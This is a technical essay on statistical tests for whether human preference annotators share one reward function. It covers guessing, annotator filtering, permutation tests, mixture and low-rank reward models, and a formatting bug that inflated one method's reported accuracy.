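| Pair of items, by how people would split without guessing | Tetrachoric correlation with guessing |
|---|---|
| Both 50–50 | 0.84 |
| Both 95–5 | 0.47 |
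| One 50–50, one 95–5 | 0.18 |

On an item that splits 95–5, most of the people who appear to disagree with the majority answered at random. Evenly split items therefore correlate mainly with each other, as do lopsided ones. With 25 items of each kind, the first factor is only a little over twice as large as the second, and the developer would see two dimensions of taste where there is one. The developer can leave out very lopsided items or use a model that allows for guessing. Random answers impose both a floor and a ceiling on choice probabilities, but the three-parameter curve has only a floor. If 20% of answers are random, the true choice probability of every response lies between 0.1 and 0.9.

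Tetrachoric correlations can also be inconsistent with each other, because the developer estimates each from a separate two-by-two table. If items 1 and 2 correlate at 0.9, and so do items 2 and 3, then items 1 and 3 must correlate at 0.62 or more. If the estimate for items 1 and 3 were 0.1, no set of traits could produce the correlation matrix, and at least one of its eigenvalues would be negative. Moran and Whiting found negative eigenvalues for two benchmarks, one of scientific coding and one of mathematics. They took these as a sign that the traits weren't normally distributed, and treated their factor results for all three reasoning benchmarks as exploratory.

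Guessing can violate that assumption, since a mixture of attentive people and random clickers doesn't follow one normal distribution. Missing data can have the same effect when different annotators answered each pair of items. Simulating answers from the fitted model, with the same missing answers as the real data, shows whether sampling error alone could explain the negative eigenvalues.

### Telling guessers from a minority

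An annotator with a loading near zero may be clicking at random or following an unrelated answer key. Loadings also vary by chance. *Competence, Agreement, and Luck* questions whether differences in estimated competence reflect real differences between people. Even when the answer key is known, the standard error of a competence D estimated from n independent items is √((1 − D²)/n), as Batchelder and Romney note. If every annotator has a true competence of 0.5, estimates from 50 items will mostly fall between 0.25 and 0.75.

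An annotator who nearly always picks the same side, such as the first response 95% of the time, may have a low loading because near-constant answers carry little information. Moran and Whiting found unusually low loadings for this reason in models with extreme rates of "yes". Counting how often each annotator picks the first response will reveal this habit.

Large negative loadings are better evidence of subgroups than small ones. *Physician professionalism* treats negative competence scores as a sign of more than one subgroup and allows up to 5% of scores to be negative. But about half of all random clickers will have slightly negative loadings, so 12 clickers among 100 annotators would be enough to exceed that limit, whereas 40 people with the opposite answer key among 1,000 annotators would stay within it. With 150 independent items, the standard error for a random clicker is about 0.08,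 so chance would not explain a loading of −0.5.

A developer can check whether annotators with low loadings agree with one another even if they are a small minority. Ten annotators make 45 pairs. If they share 150 items and all choose at random, the standard error of their average agreement is about 0.012, so even an average of 0.05 would be hard to explain by chance. The developer needs to remove position bias first, because guessers who favor the same position also agree with each other.

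Repeated items test each person's consistency separately. If the two responses swap places the second time, someone who guesses evenly chooses the same response again half the time, and a minority-group member with a competence of 0.7 does so about 75% of the time. A guesser who picks the first response 80% of the time repeats only 32% of choices. If the order stays the same, that guesser repeats 68% of them and looks almost as consistent as the minority-group member.

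Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and 15 to 20 repeats per person. For 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each, they estimate that 5% repetition costs $250. That percentage gives enough repeats in their example because each of five annotators rates 2,000 items. The median annotator in Community Alignment made only 67 judgments, so 15 repeats would have been more than a fifth of the work. Even 20 repeats are barely enough to judge individuals. If a developer keeps everyone who repeats at least 13 of 20 choices, it will keep about 13% of guessers who pick each option half the time and remove 11% of the minority members in this example.

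Related items, such as those whose responses differ clearly in length, can also help distinguish guessing from a consistent preference, without repeating items. On 60 such items, a guesser will choose the shorter response about 30 times, give or take four, and someone who prefers it 80% of the time will choose it about 48 times. This check works on existing datasets, but it misses minorities whose preferences depend on a quality the developer hasn't measured.

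### When a filter changes the majority

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They used the PluriHarms dataset, in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, so the result concerns ratings of prompts rather than choices between responses.

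Their filter checks each annotator's consistency within themes instead of on repeated items. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided the variance of each annotator's ratings within a theme by the variance of random sets of the same person's ratings. They split the annotators at the median of this inconsistency ratio. They then drew samples of five annotators and took the majority verdict, counting a rating above 50 as harmful.

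The headline numbers may overstate the effect of filtering. According to the paper's appendix, 17 verdicts changed when the samples came only from the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% figure may combine the two, since 28 verdicts would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts. If so, removing the inconsistent annotators changed only about 11% of verdicts. The abstract also says that filtering shifts mean ratings by over 13 points, but 13.19 points is the difference between the two halves, so removing one of them would move the overall average by only about 6.6. The right baseline for comparison would be removing a random half, which would also change some close verdicts.

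A more basic problem with using this ratio to measure unreliability is that prompts within a theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. An annotator who rates every privacy question at 90 gets a low ratio, while one who rates a question about securing an account at 5 and a request to stalk someone at 95 gets a high one. The second annotator may be judging case by case. Annotators with high ratios were also more permissive, with a correlation of −0.65 between the ratio and average harm rating. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a directional bias in unstable judgments, but it could equally mean that the filter removes people who see harm differently and draw finer distinctions about it.

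Prompts that ask for the same thing in different words provide better evidence of instability. One annotator rated a request for help with overriding a reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0. Across three such pairs, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. However, there were only three pairs, and one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

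Demographic and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so the filter probably doesn't disproportionately exclude a particular demographic group. However, people who share a view don't necessarily share a demographic. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that strict thresholds can exclude valid signal and that nobody yet knows whether this kind of filtering improves reward models.

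Filtering annotators can also determine the result of the test for a single key. Suppose 80 of 100 annotators share a key, ten share an unrelated one, and ten click at random. Everyone except the random clickers has a competence of 0.8. With 150 independent items, the second eigenvalue is about 7, well above the roughly 3 that noise would produce. If the developer first removes the 20 people with loadings near zero on the first factor, the second factor disappears and the data appear to have one key. Filtering out only people who contradict themselves on repeated items would remove most of the random clickers but keep most of the minority. The developer should therefore run the test before and after filtering, and read some of the choices made by anyone whose removal changes the result.

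## Testing for subgroups, named in advance or found in the data

A second factor in the agreement matrix suggests that one answer key isn't enough, but it doesn't show which annotators form a group. A developer who already suspects a division, such as one between countries, can test it directly. Otherwise, the developer has to find groups in the annotators' choices, then check that they aren't just noise or an arbitrary division of a continuous range of tastes.

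### One shared model against one per group

Suppose 70 of 100 people in one country choose response A over B, and 50 of 100 do so in another. A shared model gives everyone a 0.6 probability of choosing A, while separate models give 0.7 and 0.5. The log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities a model gave to the actual choices, is −134.6 for the shared model and −130.4 for the separate ones. The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the difference, or 8.4. Because the separate models have one extra parameter, a statistic this large would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time if the countries had the same choice probability.

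So the countries probably differ, but neither majority prefers B. We would expect roughly these numbers if A had the higher reward for everyone and annotators in the second country were much noisier. The data would contradict the single-model claim only if most people in one country preferred A and most in the other preferred B.

*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) uses this stricter kind of test to compare people's choices with their valuations. The test rejects only if the two proportions lie on opposite sides of one half and each is more than 1.645 standard errors from it. With 70 people choosing A in the first country, it would reject if 41 or fewer chose A in the second.

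For a whole dataset, the developer can separate strength from direction by fitting three models. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of five features, such as length and formality:

| Model for two countries | Parameters |
|---|---|
| One reward function, equally noisy countries | 5 |
| One reward function, a separate β for each country | 6 |
| A separate reward function for each country | 10 |

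Comparing the first model with the third gives the usual likelihood-ratio test, which also rejects when one country's data is merely noisier. Comparing the second with the third comes closer to testing the single-model claim. The third has four more parameters than the second, so by the standard chi-squared approximation the statistic must exceed 9.5 to be significant at the 5% level. That approximation fails for a neural reward model with billions of parameters, so the developer should use a small model like this one or find the threshold by shuffling.

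### Shuffling people instead of answers

The standard threshold assumes that all choices are independent, but one person's choices reflect the same taste. Suppose 20 annotators in each of two countries each judge 50 pairs of a long and a short response. In both countries, half the population chooses the long response 80% of the time and the other half chooses it 20% of the time. If the 2,000 choices were independent, the difference between the countries' rates would have a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. The true standard error is 9.7 points, because each sample may include more people of one type. A test at the 5% level that assumes independence would therefore show a significant difference between these identical countries about 65% of the time.

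A permutation test avoids this error. The developer keeps each person's 50 answers together, randomly reassigns the country labels among the 40 people, and recalculates the statistic. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how large the statistic gets when the labels are unrelated to the answers. Shuffling individual answers would break the link between answers from the same person and bring back the standard error of 2.2 points.

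The number of people limits what this test can show. With three annotators from each of two countries, there are only 20 ways to assign the country labels, so a two-sided p-value can't go below 0.1, even if each person judges thousands of items. The developer should also shuffle labels only among people recruited in the same way. In Community Alignment, for example, education was correlated with recruitment wave, so the developer should shuffle education labels only within each wave.

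Shuffling people requires identifiers, but *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes that real preference datasets pool anonymous annotators. Without identifiers, a developer can treat every answer as if it came from a different person. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, shows that this is valid if nobody answers the same question twice and answers to different questions are uncorrelated across people. The second condition fails whenever people have the consistent tastes that the developer is looking for.

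### Testing many items

If a developer tests 60 items separately at the 5% level, there is a 95% chance of at least one false positive when the items are independent and the groups don't differ. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 60, which raises the statistic required for significance from 3.8 to about 11.2. The item with a 70–50 split would no longer be significant.

Shuffling gives a less conservative correction. On each shuffle, the developer calculates the statistic for all 60 items and records the largest. An item is significant if its real statistic exceeds 95% of these maxima. This accounts for dependence between items because every shuffle keeps each person's answers together. If the developer only wants a list of items to read, controlling the expected share of false alarms on that list, for example at 10%, may be enough.

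Many small differences can also matter, even when no single item stands out. Summing the statistics over all items and again comparing the total with values from shuffled data can reveal such a pattern.

### Comparing groups without a reward model

Two groups with identical preferences can appear to have different reward functions if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong and they judged different pairs. In the earlier example about friendliness and accuracy, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C imply that A's reward is 2.1 above C's, but direct comparisons of A with C imply a gap of 4. A group that saw only the first two pairs would seem to care less about the difference between A and C than a group that compared them directly. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) gives a test of whether comparisons fit any Bradley-Terry model, which is worth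 running within each group before comparing groups.

Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, compare two groups' choice probabilities directly, pair by pair. Their statistic averages zero when the groups' probabilities are equal and grows with the squared differences between them.

A test without modelling assumptions provably needs more than one choice per pair from each group. Let p and q be the probabilities of choosing A in the two groups. The squared difference between them is p² − 2pq + q², and estimating p² or q² takes two independent choices from the same group. With only one choice per pair from each group, two groups that choose at random with equal probability on every pair look the same as two groups with firm but unrelated preferences.

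Rastogi and colleagues found that people's direct comparisons were distributed differently from comparisons derived from their numerical ratings. A developer should therefore not attribute a difference between one group's slider scores in PRISM and another group's choices in Community Alignment to taste. They also used a related test for rankings and found that sushi preferences differed by age, gender and region. The pairwise test assumes independent outcomes, so a developer whose annotators each judge many items still has to set the test's threshold by shuffling group labels between people, keeping each person's judgments together.

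This test doesn't assume a particular shape for the choice curve, but it can't distinguish groups that want different things from groups that differ in how carefully they choose.

### Differential item functioning

Educational testers often need to know whether a question is unfair to one group of students. A group may do worse on every question because it knows less, so testers compare students of equal ability and look for questions on which one group still does better than the other. They say such a question shows differential item functioning.

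*Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (Zeileis, 2024) demonstrates the method on a 13-question mathematics exam that 729 students took in Innsbruck. The Rasch model sets the log-odds of a correct answer equal to the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. Two groups took the exam one after the other, with partly different versions of the questions. Fitting separate difficulties for each group gave a likelihood-ratio statistic of 264.96, far above the threshold of 21.0 for 12 extra parameters.

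Finding the responsible questions was harder, because the model's difficulty estimates are only relative to each other. To compare groups, the analyst has to choose an anchor, a question assumed to be equally difficult for both. Almost all the other questions seemed to differ when the first question was the anchor, but only three did when the anchor was the tenth, a system of linear equations that used the same template in both groups. An automatic method that looks for an anchor that concentrates the differences in a few questions gave similar results.

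One of those three was the first question, whose two versions posed similar problems with different stories. The story in the easier version had appeared in the previous semester's exam, which students could use for practice. Zeileis suggests that familiarity explains the difference, an explanation that required knowledge of the course as well as the statistical results.

For preferences, where the majority's response again counts as the correct answer, items with one plainly off-topic response make good anchors. But the Rasch model represents carelessness as an equal drop in log-odds on every item, whereas under the single-model claim the drop is proportional to the reward gap. Suppose two items have reward gaps of 4 and 1, and β is 1 in one group and 0.5 in the other. The second group's log-odds are then lower by 2 on the first item and by 0.5 on the second. In the Rasch model, this unequal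 drop shows up as differential item functioning even though the groups share a reward function. The developer needs a version of the model in which groups can also differ in how sharply they respond to reward gaps.

Zeileis similarly used a tree to search for further groups among the Innsbruck students. The procedure tests whether difficulties vary with any recorded characteristic, splits the students on the characteristic with the strongest evidence of variation, and repeats this within each part until it finds no significant variation or the parts get too small. It corrects for the number of characteristics tested and for trying every possible cut-off.

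The tree first separated the two exam groups. It then divided the first by performance in earlier online tests and the second by the number of exam questions solved. Among the weaker students, especially in the first group, all questions were almost equally hard. In preference data, a group with similarly small differences between responses could just be choosing more randomly, so a developer should check that it prefers different responses from the other groups before giving it a separate reward model.

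### Testing whether everyone shares a direction

Si tests directly whether people agree about which option is better and differ only in how strongly they prefer it. The data come from a 2018 experiment by Clithero, in which 31 people said whether they preferred each of 17 snacks to the same reference candy bar. They answered each question ten times.

Under the hypothesis of a shared direction, each snack is either better than the candy bar for everyone or worse for everyone. If a snack is assumed to be better, the test estimates each person's probability of choosing it from their ten answers, with a minimum of 0.5. Someone who says "no" all ten times gets an estimate of 0.5 and adds 20 × ln 2, about 13.9, to the likelihood-ratio statistic. The test considers all 2¹⁷ combinations of directions and keeps the one that fits best.

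Si reports a statistic of 3363.02. A chi-squared distribution with 31 × 17 = 527 degrees of freedom gives a deliberately cautious threshold of about 580, so the test rejects the hypothesis by a wide margin.

The statistic is surprisingly large, however. At most 15 of the 31 people can be in the minority on any snack, so the largest possible value is 17 × 15 × 13.9, or about 3,535. To reach 95% of that maximum, nearly every snack would have to divide people almost evenly, with almost nobody changing their answer. That seems unlikely for 17 snacks, so the figure is worth recalculating.

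But the conclusion holds whatever directions we assume. According to the same paper, 16 people always preferred Fruit Snacks to the candy bar and ten never did, while 13 always preferred M&M's to the candy bar and 13 never did. These two snacks alone therefore contribute at least 23 × 13.9, or 319, compared with a threshold of about 81 for two snacks. Nine people consistently ranked Fruit Snacks above the candy bar and the candy bar above M&M's, while six consistently ranked them in the reverse order.

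On ordinary preference data, with one answer per person per item, the test could never reject, however divided people were. Each dissenting answer would add only 2 × ln 2, or 1.39, to the statistic. At most half the answers to an item can dissent from the better-fitting direction, so the statistic can't average more than 0.69 per answer, but the cautious threshold is always above 1 per answer.

People are also less consistent about model responses than they were about snacks. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants favoured the same response three days later in 68% of 75 comparisons, as we would expect if people had an 80% chance of choosing their preferred response each time. A dissenter who gave eight of ten answers in one direction would add 3.9 to the statistic instead of 13.9, so a developer would need more people or more repeats.

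### Searching for hidden groups

Before searching, a developer can check whether any mixture of people could explain the pooled choices. Si derives conditions that hold if every person ranks all the options on one scale of their own and their choice probabilities depend only on positions on that scale. For three responses, one condition is

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

In another part of the snack experiment, 84% of people chose KitKat over M&M's, 58% chose M&M's over Fruit Snacks, and 61% chose KitKat over Fruit Snacks. One shared scale would require the last figure to be at least 84%. A mixture of people with different rankings could produce these rates, because 0.84 + 0.58 − 0.61 is 0.81, which is between 0 and 1 as a mixture requires. Of the 680 possible sets of three snacks, 41.8% were inconsistent with a single scale and none were inconsistent with a mixture. Passing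 the mixture test is weak evidence for hidden groups, since two-thirds of randomly generated sets of three rates would also pass. The same rates could arise without any difference in taste if KitKat and Fruit Snacks were harder to compare than the other pairs.

To find out which people belong to the same group, the developer needs identifiers and a model of the groups. Anders and Batchelder extended consensus theory in 2012 to allow several answer keys for true-or-false questions. *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses* (Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder, 2014) does the same for answers on a scale. Each person follows one key, and the expected correlation between two people is the product of how closely the first follows their key, how closely the second follows theirs, and how strongly the two keys correlate. Groups with sufficiently different keys therefore produce extra factors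 in the agreement matrix.

A mixture of Bradley-Terry models replaces the answer keys with reward functions. The developer can fit it with the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between estimating who belongs to each group and estimating each group's reward function.

Suppose each annotator judges ten pairs of a long and a short response, and length is all that matters. The developer starts with a guess that there are two equally large groups, one choosing the long response 70% of the time and the other 40%. For each annotator, the algorithm calculates how probable their ten choices are under each group's model, then converts these figures into a probability of membership:

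| Long responses chosen | Probability under the 70% model | Probability under the 40% model | Probability of belonging to the 70% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 0.0052 | 0.0002 | 96% |
| 5 of 10 | 0.0004 | 0.0008 | 34% |
| 3 of 10 | 0.0001 | 0.0018 | 4% |

Next, the algorithm refits each group's model to everyone's choices, weighting each annotator by their probability of belonging to that group. If these three people were the whole dataset, the first group's rate would rise to 71%, the second's would fall to 39%, and the first group's estimated share would fall from 50% to 45%. The algorithm then recalculates the membership probabilities with the new rates and repeats both steps until the likelihood stops improving. With a full reward function, refitting is ordinary reward-model training with weighted examples.

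Group membership depends on all of a person's choices together, so the groups are sets of people, unlike the groups in Shen and colleagues' mixture. The algorithm can settle on a poor solution, so the developer should run it from many random starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood. If both groups start with identical rewards, they will stay identical.

Ordinary clustering is faster. The developer can describe each annotator by a few numbers, such as their loadings on the leading factors, and group annotators with similar numbers. But clustering treats noisy estimates as exact, so with annotator histories as short as PRISM's, the clusters would mostly reflect noise.

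Whichever method the developer uses, careless annotators can again look like a group with different preferences. Zeileis fitted a two-group mixture to the first exam group without background information and got groups of about 235 and 73 students. The smaller one had the same flattened profile the tree had found among weaker students. For preference data, the developer should let β vary within each group and check whether one group's rewards are just a scaled-down version of the other's.

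### Choosing the number of groups

Adding a group always improves the best possible fit to the data, so the developer needs a rule for when to stop. Information criteria subtract a penalty for each parameter. With five feature weights, a second group adds six parameters, its five weights and its size. Under the Akaike information criterion, the second group is worth adding if it raises twice the log-likelihood by more than 12. Under the Bayesian information criterion, the increase must exceed six times the logarithm of the sample size, which is 41 for 1,000 annotators, or 67 if the developer counts their 67,000 choices instead. The number of annotators seems the more sensible sample size because choices by the same person are not independent.

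The usual likelihood-ratio threshold doesn't apply here, because a group with no members can have any reward function without changing the fit. The developer can instead simulate datasets from the fitted one-group model, fit both the one-group and two-group models to each, and see how much the second group improves the fit by chance.

Anders and colleagues also use simulation. They fit models with different numbers of keys to the data, generate 500 artificial datasets from each model, and keep the smallest model whose datasets have eigenvalues similar to those of the original data. They tested this on simulated answers to 30 questions from 60 people, 20 for each of three keys. Models with one or two keys failed to reproduce the eigenvalues. The three-key model reproduced them and put everyone in the right group, while a four-key model left its fourth group empty.

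In other simulations, Anders and colleagues' method recovered groups with as few as six members from 30 questions. A choice between two responses carries less information than an answer on a scale, so preference data would probably require more items. Anders and colleagues warn that their method, like the single-key test, can still miss small groups or groups with similar keys.

The developer can also check whether the same groups appear when the analysis is repeated on different people. To do this, the developer fits the mixture to two random halves of the annotators, uses each fit to classify everyone, and compares the classifications. The comparison must first match the groups across fits, because their numbering is arbitrary and group 1 in one fit may be group 2 in the other. If the classifications differ substantially, there is reason to doubt the groups, though groups that do reappear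 may still not be distinct.

The developer also has to test any group on choices that weren't used to define it. Suppose everyone chooses at random between a long and a short response, ten times. On average, people who chose the long response more than five times would have chosen it 66% of the time, and those who chose it fewer than five times would have chosen it 34% of the time. A test on these same choices would find a large difference between the two groups, even though everyone chose at random. On ten new items, both groups would choose the long response about half the time.

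### When the data can't identify the groups

Different populations can produce the same choices if each person makes only a few. In one population, half the people choose the long response 70% of the time and half choose it 30% of the time. In another, 80% of people choose it 40% of the time and 20% choose it 90% of the time. If each person makes two such choices, 29% of people in each population will choose the long response twice, 42% once and 29% never, so no method can use those data to tell the populations apart.

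A third choice can in principle distinguish the two populations, because 18.5% of people in one would choose the long response all three times, compared with 19.7% in the other. But it would take over 4,000 annotators for that difference to reach two standard errors. Collecting more choices from each annotator helps more than adding annotators. The same problem arises with full reward functions, where the developer also needs the groups to have judged enough of the same items.

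### A smooth range of tastes can look like groups

A mixture model assumes that groups exist and estimates where they are. If tastes vary smoothly, it will still divide the range into as many groups as the developer requests. Suppose preferences for response length follow a bell curve and we know each person's preference exactly. The best division into two clusters accounts for 64% of the variance, three for 81% and four for 88%, even though the curve has no natural boundaries.

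These clusters can be very stable. If a developer finds the best two-way division separately in two random samples of 500 people, the two divisions will classify about 97% of people the same way, because both samples come from the same bell curve.

Information criteria don't solve this problem, because they only rank the models the developer tries. With enough data they may favour several groups because several groups approximate a curve better than one does. The developer should therefore include a model in which people differ continuously, such as the low-rank model of Eldagla and colleagues, which gives each person their own weights.

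People in the middle of the range provide the clearest evidence of whether a population has distinct groups. In the two-group population, half the people choose the long response 70% of the time and half choose it 30% of the time. A smooth population can have the same average and variance (a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 2.6). With three choices per person, both populations give identical results. With 20 choices per person, about 77 of 1,000 annotators in the smooth population would choose the long response exactly ten times, compared with about 31 in the two-group population. Finding many people between two supposed groups is therefore a reason to doubt that the groups are distinct.

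Even if people don't fall into distinct groups, two or three models might serve them better than one. But the developer would then be choosing where to draw the boundaries, and the models on either side of a boundary might serve someone near it equally well.

### Hidden groups and demographic groups

Real hidden groups may not match any category in the annotators' profiles. Suppose one hidden group chooses A on a contested item 90% of the time and a second group chooses it 10% of the time. If the first group makes up 60% of one country and 40% of another, and the second group makes up the rest, the countries choose A 58% and 42% of the time. The countries differ by only 16 points, while the hidden groups differ by 80. Knowing someone's country lets us predict their choice correctly 58% of the time, while knowing their hidden group raises that to 90%.

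If both countries had the same mix of the two groups, their rates would be identical, and comparing them would not reveal the groups. Finding no differences by country, age or gender is therefore weak evidence that everyone shares a reward function.

Finding a demographic difference doesn't show that the category defines the groups either. In the example with a 60–40 split, 40% of people in each country belong to the smaller group there. A separate reward model for each country would still favour the response these people usually reject.

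## Whether subgroup or individual models predict new choices better

If some annotators follow a different reward function from the rest, a model that uses the annotator's identity or subgroup should predict new choices better than one that doesn't. A developer can test this by fitting a shared model and a model with subgroup or individual rewards to the same choices, then comparing their held-out accuracy. The test works even when a dataset has too few shared items for an agreement matrix. Published gains range from zero to several percentage points, and much of the variation comes from the studies' different baselines.

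### Why large differences can produce small gains

For any one item, a shared model predicts the same choice for everyone. Knowing the annotator can raise accuracy only by reversing that prediction.

Suppose only length matters, and one response is always longer by the same amount. Annotators' weights on length follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The shared model always predicts the longer response and is right 72.1% of the time. A model given each annotator's exact weight would predict the shorter response for the 2.3% of annotators with negative weights. Most of them prefer it only slightly, so accuracy would rise to 72.3%.

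Log loss, which also depends on how well the predicted probabilities fit, would fall by 4%, from 0.592 to 0.569. But unlike accuracy, it would also improve if annotators differed only in β, so a developer who uses log loss should first give the shared model a separate β for each annotator.

Inconsistent answers limit the gain further. The repeat judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggest that people pick their preferred response about 80% of the time. If two groups of equal size prefer opposite responses on 5% of items, knowing someone's group raises accuracy on those items from 50% to 80%. That adds only 1.5 points to overall accuracy, so a gain of a point or two can reflect a real division between groups.

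### Features in place of shared items

PRISM participants mostly judged different responses, so a model has to link their choices through features of the text. It usually takes these from an embedding, a list of several thousand numbers that a language model computes from a prompt and a response. Low-rank reward models then use the formula

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) V w_u

Here e(x, y) is the embedding, each of the K columns of V is a reward component that all annotators share, and w_u contains annotator u's weights on those components. If the embedding has 4,096 numbers, a separate linear reward function for each annotator needs 4,096 weights per person. With eight shared components, each person needs only eight weights once V is known, and everyone's choices help to estimate V.

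LoRe uses this formula with non-negative weights, so it needs two opposite components to represent people with opposite tastes. Eldagla and colleagues confirmed this on synthetic annotators. LoRe with two components predicted 88.8% of held-out choices, almost exactly as many as their own method did with one component and weights that could be positive or negative.

The fitted weights don't reliably identify types of people, because the columns of V can be mixed in any reversible way without changing any prediction, as long as the weights are adjusted to compensate. A developer looking for groups can instead compare the rewards that annotators' models give to the same responses, since those rewards don't depend on how the columns are mixed.

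In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced Decomposed Reward Models, a similar-looking method that finds dimensions of text instead. For each of 550,000 comparisons, they subtracted the embedding of the rejected response from that of the chosen one. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these differences varied most, and used each direction as a reward function. The method uses no annotator identities. It would find the same components even if every annotator had chosen the other response, because reversing all the differences doesn't change how they vary.

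The components can still be useful. One of them picked the preferred response in 96% of comparisons about humour, while an ordinary reward model trained on the same data did so in 69%. Luo and colleagues reported the best of 100 components for each category, but luck can't explain the 96%, because the best of 100 components choosing at random would score about 64% on 80 comparisons. The result shows only that responses differ in humour, not that some people consistently value humour more than others.

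### What happens when the personal part is removed

Eldagla and colleagues designed Reward Basis Decomposition to separate shared from personal preferences. They write each annotator's weights as

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

where w̄ is common to everyone and δ_u is the annotator's personal departure. Fitting maximises the likelihood of all the choices, with one penalty on the size of the shared reward and another on the size of the departures. Comparing the fitted model's accuracy with and without δ_u measures what the personal part contributes, with no other difference in data or method.

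The researchers used 200 annotators from the English part of Community Alignment, with a median of 225 preference pairs per annotator, from about 75 choices. They also used 1,029 PRISM participants, with a median of 15 held-out pairs per participant. They took embeddings from an open reward model with 8 billion parameters, which they kept fixed.

On Community Alignment, the open reward model alone correctly predicted 64% of held-out pairs, while Reward Basis Decomposition predicted 67%. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, so the three-point improvement came from the shared part.

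The 0.0019 is the standard deviation across runs with different random seeds and numbers of components, and it understates the uncertainty from having only 200 annotators. For example, if the personal part changed the prediction on 5% of the 9,010 held-out pairs, the accuracy difference would have a standard error of about 0.4 points, allowing for three pairs per choice. The result would then rule out a gain of several points but not a gain of half a point.

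The researchers checked whether their penalty on personal departures had suppressed real preferences. They tried nine strengths, including no penalty, and found no gain at any strength. They also found no gain among the 37 annotators with at least 250 pairs. In another test, they fitted the shared part to 140 annotators and then learned only δ_u for 60 new ones. Personal rewards were less accurate than the shared reward by 1.2 points with five pairs from each new annotator and by 0.5 points with 50 pairs.

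### Could the method have found personal preferences?

A null result means little if the method would have missed existing preferences, so Eldagla and colleagues tried the method on their 60 synthetic annotators, whose tastes were known and often conflicted. On one split of this data, a single shared reward predicted 52% of held-out choices, while rewards fitted to each annotator predicted 91%.

They also used a wrong-person control, which predicts each annotator's choices with a reward fitted to someone else. Averaged over four runs, the synthetic annotators' own rewards beat other annotators' rewards by 40 points. On PRISM and Community Alignment the difference was about zero. If the penalty has made everyone's reward almost identical, another annotator's reward will predict about as well and the comparison adds little, so the runs without a penalty are better evidence.

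Next, they added artificial preferences to PRISM itself. They divided participants into two groups and replaced the existing difference between chosen and rejected embeddings along one direction with a fixed difference, positive for one group and negative for the other. With 15 pairs per person, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. PRISM's short histories are therefore long enough to detect a division between groups if it is strong enough.

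But the planted division was very strong. The planted difference was half as long as a typical difference between two responses. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the natural difference along a random direction is about 1/64 of the total length, so the planted one was roughly 32 times as large. The only weaker signal the researchers tried was zero, so the test can't rule out weaker preferences.

They also tested only two datasets and one embedding model. Even on synthetic data, the method matched only about half the annotators to their own reward. The embeddings are a particular concern because they came from a reward model already trained on pooled preferences, and that training may have discarded distinctions on which people disagree.

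### A formatting error that produced 98% accuracy

While comparing their method with LoRe, Eldagla and colleagues found an error in LoRe's released code. The code stored each chosen response as text and each rejected response as a list, so rejected responses reached the model with brackets and quotation marks around them. The model could identify rejected responses by these marks without learning anything about preferences.

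Held-out accuracy was about 98%. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses identically, it fell to about 59%, no better than the base reward model. The LoRe researchers told them privately that the formatting error had affected the published accuracies. The same error had also spoiled the first PRISM embeddings that Eldagla and colleagues made for their own study.

Testing on held-out data doesn't catch such an error, because the brackets appear in the test set as well. The 98% accuracy was itself suspicious, since people don't repeat their own choices that consistently. A more general check is to randomly swap which response the raw data records as chosen, then rerun every step, including the formatting. Accuracy should fall to 50%, but with this error it would have stayed near 98%. Swapping the labels after computing the embeddings would miss the error, because the brackets would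 stay with the original responses.

LoRe also did poorly on the corrected data. On Community Alignment, it predicted 99.5% of the training pairs but only 61% of held-out ones, worse than the base model. A developer who compared corrected LoRe only with the base model might conclude that personal models make predictions worse, when the problem was overfitting. Reward Basis Decomposition avoids this confusion by removing the personal part from a single fitted model.

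### Gains from country models

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models for seven countries in PRISM: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. It held out 15% of each country's participants for testing. Its method starts from a "global" reward model and keeps only the training pairs on which a country's annotators disagreed with that model. It gives less weight to pairs where the global model strongly favoured the rejected response, since these may reflect errors or extreme views.

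The abstract reports improvements of up to 7 points over a baseline, but that baseline is also a country model, trained on all of the same country's pairs. The improvement therefore measures the benefit of filtering and weighting, not of using separate country models. The gains were also uneven. In the OpenAssistant results, the largest was 6.7 points, in Mexico, for a version that gained only 0.6 points on average. A tuned version gained 1.3 points on average and 2.5 in Mexico.

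The global model predicted 58.6% of test pairs correctly on average, and the baseline country models predicted 62.1%. This 3.6-point gain may not come from modeling countries separately, since any training on PRISM could have produced it. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted one shared reward to PRISM participants from all countries, accuracy rose by 4.3 points over their base model. The comparison is rough because the base models and test sets differ.

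Oh and colleagues would need to compare each country's model with one trained on the same number of pairs from other countries. They would also need more people, because a country with 60 participants would have only nine in its test set. At PRISM's average of about 41 pairs per person, the model's accuracy for that country would have a standard error of at least 2.5 percentage points.

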